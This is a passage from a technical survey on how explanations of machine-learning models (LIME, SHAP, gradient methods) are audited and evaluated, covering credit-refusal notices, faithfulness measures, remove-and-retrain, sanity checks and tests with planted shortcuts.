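Applicants might try to expose false explanations by pooling the ones they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analyze this idea in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They treat an explanation as a region around a person together with a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. This roughly describes LIME, but not SHAP, which has no clear region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. An auditor who sees only the decisions and explanations for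 a random sample of people needs to find several people in the same region to estimate this error.

If a model has ten independent features and a region covers a tenth of the population on each, the region contains one person in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), so the auditor would probably never find a second person in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an audit requires becomes enormous as regions shrink, and conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations of complex models in this way. They recommend an independent auditor with more access to the model.

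An auditor able to submit invented applicants could put as many as necessary in the same region. But *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* points out that explanations are then usually redundant, because testing the decisions directly is better, for instance by changing an applicant's sex and comparing the scores.

Explanations could still help with such an audit. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they significantly reduced the average number of queries needed, although the worst-case guarantees were much weaker. The paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations for future work, so this reduction may not hold when the auditor has reason to distrust the company.

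### Contesting a decision

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) argues that people need an explanation to contest a decision, but that a counterfactual is unlikely to be enough in court. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain why the usual methods provide such weak grounds for a challenge. They distinguish people who contest a decision because they believe it was wrong from people who seek recourse, who accept the decision and ask what to change to get a different one next time.

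Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This is implausible, so the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but its decision about this one may still be right. A counterfactual might show that the model rejected one application but would approve an almost identical one. At least one of those decisions then looks wrong, but it could be the approval.

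Lenders want to approve people who will repay, so Freiesleben and colleagues look instead for evidence that should persuade lenders by that standard. An applicant could show that the lender used incorrect data, such as the wrong income, and that correcting it would reverse the decision. The applicant could also show that the lender overlooked a fact that would outweigh the prediction, or that other equally well-supported models would have approved the loan. Such models can rank features differently, and when they disagree about the decision, the lender has no good reason to prefer the one that refused.

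Attributions can help an applicant decide which of 130 recorded answers to check first, but the applicant needs the record itself to find out whether an answer is wrong. Showing that other models disagree also requires training those models or obtaining their predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people some rights to this evidence.

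## How can an explanation be checked when nobody knows the right one?

A lender that tells applicants why it refused them should check that the reasons are accurate, but it has no correct explanation of its model to compare them with. It can instead use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to altered inputs, then test that prediction. But one explanation can support several predictions, and some may be right while others are wrong.

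### Keeping the chosen words or deleting them

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, defines two measures for rationales:

sufficiency = P(label, given the full text) − P(label, given only the rationale)

comprehensiveness = P(label, given the full text) − P(label, given the text without the rationale)

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the chosen words alone produce nearly the same prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence when those words are removed.

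In the food example, the model outputs 1 for the full text, so both scores are easy to work out:

| Rationale | Output from rationale alone | Output from the other words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| about, everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| food, about | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Food" gets the best possible sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness in the table. Both scores are right, because the word is enough to produce the output but the model can also produce it without that word. "Food, about" scores best on both measures, although "about" makes no difference while "food" is present. It scores well because deleting both words removes "food" and also "about", which is part of the pair that could have replaced "food".

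*ERASER* scores an attribution by taking the highest-ranked 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words as rationales and averaging the results. For the food text, using rationales of one and two words, the order "food, about, everything" gets an average sufficiency of 0 and an average comprehensiveness of 0.5. The order "about, everything, food" gets 0.5 and 0, so the averages favour the ranking that puts "food" first.

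On movie reviews, LIME's average comprehensiveness was 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. But attention agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores. Someone who judged by the human markings would therefore have preferred attention and thought LIME hardly better than chance.

### Predicting the size of each change

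An attribution gives numbers, so we can also ask whether they predict how far the output will fall. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the attribution, x the input, f the model, and I a random change to the input. When the change is a deletion, φ·I is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. Lower infidelity is better.

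In the food example, deleting one word at a time gave all three words an attribution of 0, while their Shapley values were 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The table compares both methods with the actual change in the model's output for every set of words we could delete.

| Words deleted | Actual drop | Squared error of 0, 0, 0 | Drop predicted by Shapley values | Squared error of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
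| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| food | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 16/36 |
| about | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| everything | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| food, about | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| food, everything | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| about, everything | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 4/36 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over only the three single deletions, the zeros have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have (16 + 1 + 1)/36 ÷ 3, or 0.167, so the zeros score better. Over all eight deletion sets, the zeros have 3/8, or 0.375, and the Shapley values have 24/36 ÷ 8, or 0.083, so the ranking reverses even though the model and the two attributions are the same.

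The equal-weight surrogate's weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 have an infidelity of 0.125 over the eight sets, which is worse than that of the Shapley values. The surrogate fits the model's outputs on these eight texts as closely as any linear formula can, but it predicts 1.25 for the full text, and infidelity measures every change from the model's actual output of 1. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.078, for an attribution of 0.625, 0.125 and 0.125, which none of the three methods produces.

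### Measures that favour particular methods

Infidelity can be minimized directly, so each choice of perturbations has its own best explanation. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best explanation is single deletion when the perturbations remove one feature at a time, and the gradient when they change one feature by a tiny amount. Shapley values are best when the deletion sets are weighted as in Kernel SHAP. Choosing one of these perturbation distributions therefore determines which method will score best, if that method is in the comparison.

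This circularity appears in a benchmark of LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*). Feature ablation, the tabular form of single deletion, replaces one feature at a time with its average value and records the change in the output. One of the benchmark's measures, Faithfulness Estimate, also perturbs features and checks how well the changes in the output match the attributions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

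Pereira and colleagues grouped the results by model accuracy. For cases that all the models classified correctly, the group averages on this measure ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Ablation often reached 0.98 or more, which Pereira and colleagues say is because the method and the measure use similar perturbations.

LIME's low scores may also reflect its settings. The benchmark used a narrow bandwidth and 200 perturbations per explanation, while the original software uses 5,000 by default. It also perturbed features by adding random noise, so LIME's weights were probably closer to slopes than to the effect of replacing a feature. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing these two kinds of attribution separately.

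The benchmark's other measures gave different results. Selectivity, which replaces features in order of importance and measures how quickly the output falls, barely separated the methods. In the group of least accurate models, for example, all three averaged 0.63 or 0.64. Average sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Steadier explanations score lower, and one that never changed would score a perfect 0. In one group of accurate models, LIME had the worst Faithfulness Estimate but was the steadiest method, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.64 for ablation and 1.36 for Kernel SHAP.

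Scores also depend on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP's rank faithfulness averaged about 0.62 across several equally good models of Californian house prices, where random attributions would score about 0. Scores were only about 0.3 on a wine dataset with 11 correlated chemical features. A score of 0.5 would therefore be poor for the house-price data but good for the wine data, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline on the same data.

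A method can also score well because its designers optimized it for the measure. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examine versions of Integrated Gradients that use image generators to build a path from a reference image to the real one. One version steers its path with a component trained on the same measure its designers used to test it. With the steering switched off, it kept at least 96 per cent of its best score. Kavak and Wachinger also compared 15 methods on nine measures. A version without a generator, which averages over straight paths from random-noise images, came first on seven measures and second on the other two.

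### Removing features and training again

Some explanation methods delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes, and some tests of explanations do the same. Both rely on inputs unlike the model's training data, so such a test may confirm an explanation that reflects only how the model reacts to incomplete inputs.

Someone can also exploit this weakness with a model that behaves normally on whole texts but differently on texts with words missing. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to game *ERASER*'s measures. On reports of medical trials, it raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 without changing the model's accuracy score. It also raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, so LIME then scored barely higher than words picked at random.

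One solution is to train the model on inputs with parts missing, as Madsen and colleagues do with Steerling-8B. Another is to train a new model for the test, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) do in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs, but only 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with an average colour. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in this way, accuracy was 63.53 per cent. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained enough information to identify most of them.

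Their procedure, remove-and-retrain, works as follows:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the pixels that the explanations rank highest, say the top 30 per cent, in both sets.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

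A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. By this standard, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that discards negative values as it works back through the network) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image did far better.

Hooker and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were removed.

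However, the retrained network differs from the one that produced the explanations, and it may get the same information from other features. Suppose a lending model relies entirely on income, but the debt ratio would predict repayment just as well. Removing income and retraining would leave accuracy unchanged, so an explanation that correctly identified income would look worthless. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages and looking for the sudden drop in accuracy when the last of a redundant group is removed.

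Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a ranking can improve its score while losing all information about the model. In a version of their example, the inputs are two independent coin tosses and the correct label is the result of the first. Some models use the first toss, others mistakenly use the second, and an accurate explanation points to the one the model uses. When that is the second toss, removing it leaves the first, so a retrained model can still predict the label. A rule that always points to the first toss uses no information about the model, yet it gets the best possible score because retrained models can only guess once that toss is removed.

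Song and colleagues blurred the maps that explanation methods had produced for photographs. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because the pixels removed according to a blurred map form solid patches, while those removed according to a sharp map are scattered, so their neighbours still show what was there. The arrangement mattered even when the pixels were chosen without using the network. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent without a random half of the pixels, but 28 per cent when the missing half was a single random rectangle.

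Remove-and-retrain can therefore show that a set of pixels held information that a network of this design needs for the task, but not that the original network used those pixels.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation should change if the model changes enough. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turn this into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can memorize the labels of its training images but can only guess on new ones, so its explanations should differ from those of a properly trained network. If a method explained a medical scan the same way whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, a doctor could not use the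 explanation to learn how scans relate to diagnoses.

Gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Randomizing the model's weights hardly changed its maps, which looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, so someone comparing them by eye could have missed how much they had changed. But the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero when the rankings accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the label.

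These tests can rule out a method for some purposes, but passing them shows only that the explanation responds to the model. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless numbers would pass. A failure can depend on the example. On this text, single deletion gives three zeros both for the food model and for a model that always outputs 1, so it would fail, although it can give the two models different scores on other texts.

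*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results of sanity checks depend on the images used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. It therefore passed the modified test, as plain gradients did. When a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight it whatever the network has learned.

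An outsider can't scramble or retrain a vendor's model. But these tests evaluate explanation methods, so researchers can run them on their own networks. The more similar the vendor's model is to those networks, the more useful the results are to the outsider.

### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because each settles three questions differently. A measure has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number:

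faithfulness = A over x′ of ℓ(s(x), s(x′))

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, x is the original input and x′ is an altered one. ℓ is the rule for rating each model response, and A combines the ratings, usually by averaging. The explanation affects the choice of x′, the rule ℓ, or both.

| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | score stays high | single comparison |
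| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | score falls | single comparison |
| Infidelity | a chosen set of perturbations | change matches the attributions | average |

Shanklin and colleagues express eight published measures in this way. Remove-and-retrain doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

They also prove that a different explanation of the same prediction can score best on each of the three measures in the table. Their model has four yes/no features and outputs 1 when all are present, and adding a feature never lowers its output. One attribution exactly matches the effect of deleting any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But with only its top two features present, the model outputs just 0.05, so the attribution's sufficiency is 0.95. A different attribution scores best on each of the other two measures.

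Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. The measures might be imperfect estimates of one quantity, in which case better estimates would agree. Or the requirement that an explanation describe the model accurately might be incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. They argue for the third reason, because a rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. The food example supports their view. Its scores are exact, so measurement error can't explain why "food" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

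On this view, whoever chooses a measure has to justify its three choices by what the explanation is for.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which state the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose how it selects the reasons. In 2025 the government withdrew guidance that said the duty to give accurate reasons covers lenders that use complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

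Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a particular measure of faithfulness, so they can ask whether the notice's purpose justifies that measure.

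The choice of reference profile can change the main reason. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income raises the score by one point and each extra percentage point of debt ratio lowers it by one. An applicant earns $45,000 and has a debt ratio of 50 per cent. Compared with someone who only just qualifies, with $50,000 and 35 per cent, the applicant loses 5 points on income and 15 on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with a strong applicant, with $80,000 and 30 per cent, the applicant loses 35 points on income and 20 on debt, so income is the main reason.

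Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is meant to help applicants see where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

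The purpose of the notice is less useful for deciding how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting only the figure for credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

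If comprehensiveness is measured on the log-odds, a different notice scores highest. Replacing missed payments and credit use with the reference values lowers the log-odds by 7, while replacing missed payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this example but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect. Single deletion has the same problem in the food example. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values must explain why a factor's share of the score should determine whether the applicant is told about it. They don't propose an alternative rule.

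### Do conflicting measures make faithfulness a poor goal?

Some researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues quote one study that found some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" and another, by Azzolin and colleagues, suggesting that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal" for neural networks that work on graphs. Azzolin and colleagues also recommend adapting the measure to the task, so the two sides disagree less than the quotation suggests.

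The pessimists' conclusion seems too strong where the use of an explanation determines which question to ask. Someone who wants to know whether "food" is enough for the prediction can use sufficiency and ignore the low comprehensiveness. But a purpose may settle one choice and leave another open, as in the credit case. A lender could then try several measures and report the one that makes its notices look best. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind an attribution, and a similar list for measures would at least make the choices behind them visible. Requiring the lender to choose and justify a measure before seeing any scores would make selective reporting harder.

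The complaint about reliability is harder to answer. A regulator could have good reasons for choosing comprehensiveness and still get a misleading score, because the model might respond to incomplete applications in ways unrelated to how it treats real ones.

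## What do tests with a known answer show?

Researchers can check an explanation method more directly by using it where they know the correct answer. They can explain a model simple enough to read, train a model on data generated by a known rule, or plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the model has learned it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

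### The rule behind the data and the rule in the model

A model trained on data from a known rule may learn a different rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation identifies the features that influence the prediction, even if they are the wrong ones.

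Suppose researchers label texts by the rule in the food example, and every training text with both "about" and "everything" also contains "food". A network whose output depends only on whether "food" is present would label all of these texts correctly. For the text "food about everything", the network's Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0, but the rule's are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A test that uses the rule's values as the correct answer would therefore count the faithful explanation as wrong, and give a perfect score to one that credits two words with no effect on the network's output. Running the network on "about everything" would show that it doesn't follow the rule, since the rule gives 1 and the network gives 0.

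*AttributionLab* (2023) makes the same objection to artificial datasets in general. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that when an explanation fails such a test, we can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. SOCRAT's test on a pronunciation dictionary had a mild form of this problem, because its hand-made links described English spelling.

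### Models that people can read

If a model is readable, the correct explanation can be read from it directly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016 on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one review. They then measured recall, the share of those features that appeared in LIME's list of ten. Average recall was above 90 per cent for both types of model on both sets of reviews. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction, as in the food example.

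Recall doesn't measure the size or sign of the weights, and irrelevant words don't lower it. If a tree used four words of a review, an explanation that listed those four and six others would still score 100 per cent.

Success on these models also may not carry over to complex ones. A logistic regression adds up one contribution per word before it calculates a probability, so LIME's linear surrogate already has nearly the right form. Deleting most of a text also doesn't change what each remaining word contributes. Small trees allow some interactions between words, but a large network may respond to word order, to combinations of many words and to the gaps LIME creates by deleting words. It also may not rely on a short list of words that LIME could recover.

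Later tests on readable models gave less favourable results. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), LIME's explanation of a logistic regression trained on medical text shared only two features with the model's own list, while SHAP's matched it almost exactly. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME and SHAP with the true contributions in two kinds of readable model on 20 datasets. The rank correlations varied widely and were sometimes close to zero or negative. The choice of measure also mattered, since LIME was closer than SHAP to the true contributions on two distance measures, but a third method did best on rank correlation.

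Some of these low scores may come from the definition of the correct answer. For a logistic regression, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient multiplied by its value. In their example, two yes/no features both have a coefficient of 0.422 and the input has only the first, so the true contributions are 0.422 and 0. If each feature is present in half of the data, SHAP gives 0.422 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.211 and 0.422 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.211. Lacking the second feature does lower the score compared with the average, as SHAP's negative value indicates, but the test's definition gives that feature a contribution of 0.

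Other studies use the coefficients alone as the correct explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) objects that this gives every input the same explanation, although local explanations are supposed to differ between inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a model can also have several correct explanations for one input, just as the food example has two sufficient rationales.

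### Birds, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate the correct answer from the trained model, so it describes what the model does even when the model is wrong. Their framework builds on FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on their combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body. A program can redraw a bird without its wings and fill in the background behind them. The importance of the wings is then

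g = f(bird) − f(bird without wings)

where f is the model's output. FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so the altered images are not off-distribution.

The framework has three versions. The first turns the birds into black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes, and the model is ResNet50, a standard image network. The second records the distance from the bird's centre to each point along its outline, which gives a series of up to 1,251 numbers. A linear classifier predicts the class from features that a program called MultiRocket extracts from this series. The third uses tables with three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and a small neural network. The label is 1 if

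0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

For the tables, a feature's importance is how much the network's output falls when the feature decreases by one step. The models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for outlines and 0.98 for tables.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods, though not every method on every version. RISE averages the model's outputs over many random masks. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a reference input. LORE fits a decision tree to artificial neighbours of the input. The two forms of T-SHAP calculate Shapley values for stretches of a series.

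In the table below, "overlap" measures how closely the explanation's distribution of importance matches the correct answer, with a maximum of 1. AUC measures how often the parts that matter score higher than randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Outlines, overlap | Outlines, AUC | Tables, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
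| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | | | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | | | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | | | 0.636 |
| T-SHAP, regions | | | 0.386 | 0.490 | |
| T-SHAP, windows | | | 0.424 | 0.490 | |
| LORE | | | | | 0.784 |

By a third measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, LIME did best on silhouettes, RISE on outlines and the gradient on tables. LIME therefore came first on two measures for silhouettes and last on the other. Its patches separated the bird from the background, so it gave the background little importance, but it couldn't identify which parts of the bird mattered. The lack of internal edges in a silhouette probably made it hard to divide the bird into useful patches.

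The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the test measured the effect of a step of 0.01, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Suppose the features are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The sum in the rule is 0.5 + 0.177 + 0.088 = 0.765, so the label is 1. Lowering the first feature by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while the same step in the second reduces it by 0.0028. For a network that follows the rule closely, the test would therefore treat ranking the first feature last as correct. But setting that feature to zero would reduce the sum to 0.265 and change the label. LIME, Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all used zero as their reference value, so they explained the output relative to zero, while the test scored the effect of a small step.

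The known answer for the birds has the same weakness as single deletion, so this test would mark the Shapley values in the food example as wrong. A low score therefore shows that a method is a poor guide to the effect of removing one part or taking one small step, but the method may still have correctly calculated what it was designed to measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also caution that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real applications, where nobody can remove a feature such as income as cleanly as a bird's wings.

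### Planted words

Planting a shortcut in real data makes the test more realistic. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added texts with special tokens to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second one is also present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

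They then confirmed that the models used the tokens. On new texts labelled by the shortcut, models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, as expected by chance.

The table shows precision, the share of an explanation's top tokens that belong to the shortcut. The top one or two tokens are counted, depending on the shortcut's size. BERT is a language model from Google, and an LSTM is an older type of network. Each range covers the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 perturbations, and the gradient score is the length of the gradient for each token.

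| Shortcut | LIME, BERT | Gradient, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Token in context | 0.59–0.88 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Ordered pair | 0.71–0.78 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME almost always found a single token but often missed part of a pair, so someone who tested only single tokens would have overestimated it. The gradient was excellent for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in each pair. For BERT, the precision of Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.10 to 0.99 across datasets, shortcuts and versions of the method. A pass therefore shows that a particular version of a method can find a particular type of shortcut in a particular type of model.

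Real shortcuts are usually harder to find than planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers that largely ignore a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", which is made up of several ordinary words. The planted tokens appeared nowhere in the original texts and always indicated the right label in the added ones. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut by adding a coloured block to between 0 and 100 per cent of each class's training images. As a classifier comes to rely more on the block, a good explanation method should give less importance to the real content of the images.

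### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

A developer who knows about a planted token can look for it in the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't suspect a planted signal. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tested whether a network relied on the signal by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes and measuring how often the prediction switched to the class with the planted signal. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every planted signal.

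They compared heatmaps, which show the importance of each pixel, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious network's gradient map had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal network did not rely on the tag, but its map still scored 0.56. For dogs, the normal network's map scored 0.76, higher than the spurious network's 0.71. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the experimenters knew it was there.

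On hand X-rays without a tag, the two networks' gradient maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.37. But a user would see only one network's map, and nothing in it would point to a tag that wasn't in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw influential training images, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user names. The table gives median ratings.

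| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the spurious network one point lower than people who saw none, but they didn't reject it. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV had a median rating below the middle of the scale. Someone who already suspects the tag could instead paste it onto untagged images and count how many predictions change, which is how the experimenters identified the spurious networks.

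Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain information that people can't see. They also criticized the similarity scores because, in one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and ideal maps scored 1. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to use Integrated Gradients maps to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on maps from networks it had not seen. On one set of simple shapes, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time, even for images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class it indicated. On another set, its accuracy for such images was 59 to 69 per cent.

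This shows that the information is there, but the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that shortcut was already known. A user who doesn't know the shortcut can't train such a classifier, and so can't use one to find it.

Recent methods look for unsuspected shortcuts in the training images or inside the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a planted patch. The patch was only in the training images, so a heatmap of a misclassified test image couldn't reveal it, but tracing the prediction back to the training images did. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for concepts inside a network that become more active when a training step corrects a missed case and less active when it corrects a false alarm. Someone who can only query the model can't use either method.

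### Highlighted because it is bright

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, offer an explanation for the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the photographs, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

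Clark and colleagues then used five attribution methods to explain predictions for the same photographs with and without the watermark. In all three groups of networks, pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance with the watermark and about the average without it. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common on cats and dogs accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent.

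In a well-known case from 2019, a heatmap showed that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the heatmap might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

However, their test does not fully separate the two kinds of known answer. A watermark that is unrelated to the label can still affect a model's predictions. When the watermark appeared on half of the test photographs, the AUC of networks trained without it fell from 0.90 to 0.87, so it did affect their predictions. A faithful explanation of those predictions could therefore give it some importance.

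In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, so that 0 meant white instead of black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy was similar, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Methods that measure contributions relative to zero would behave this way, because the reversal changes the reference from black to white.

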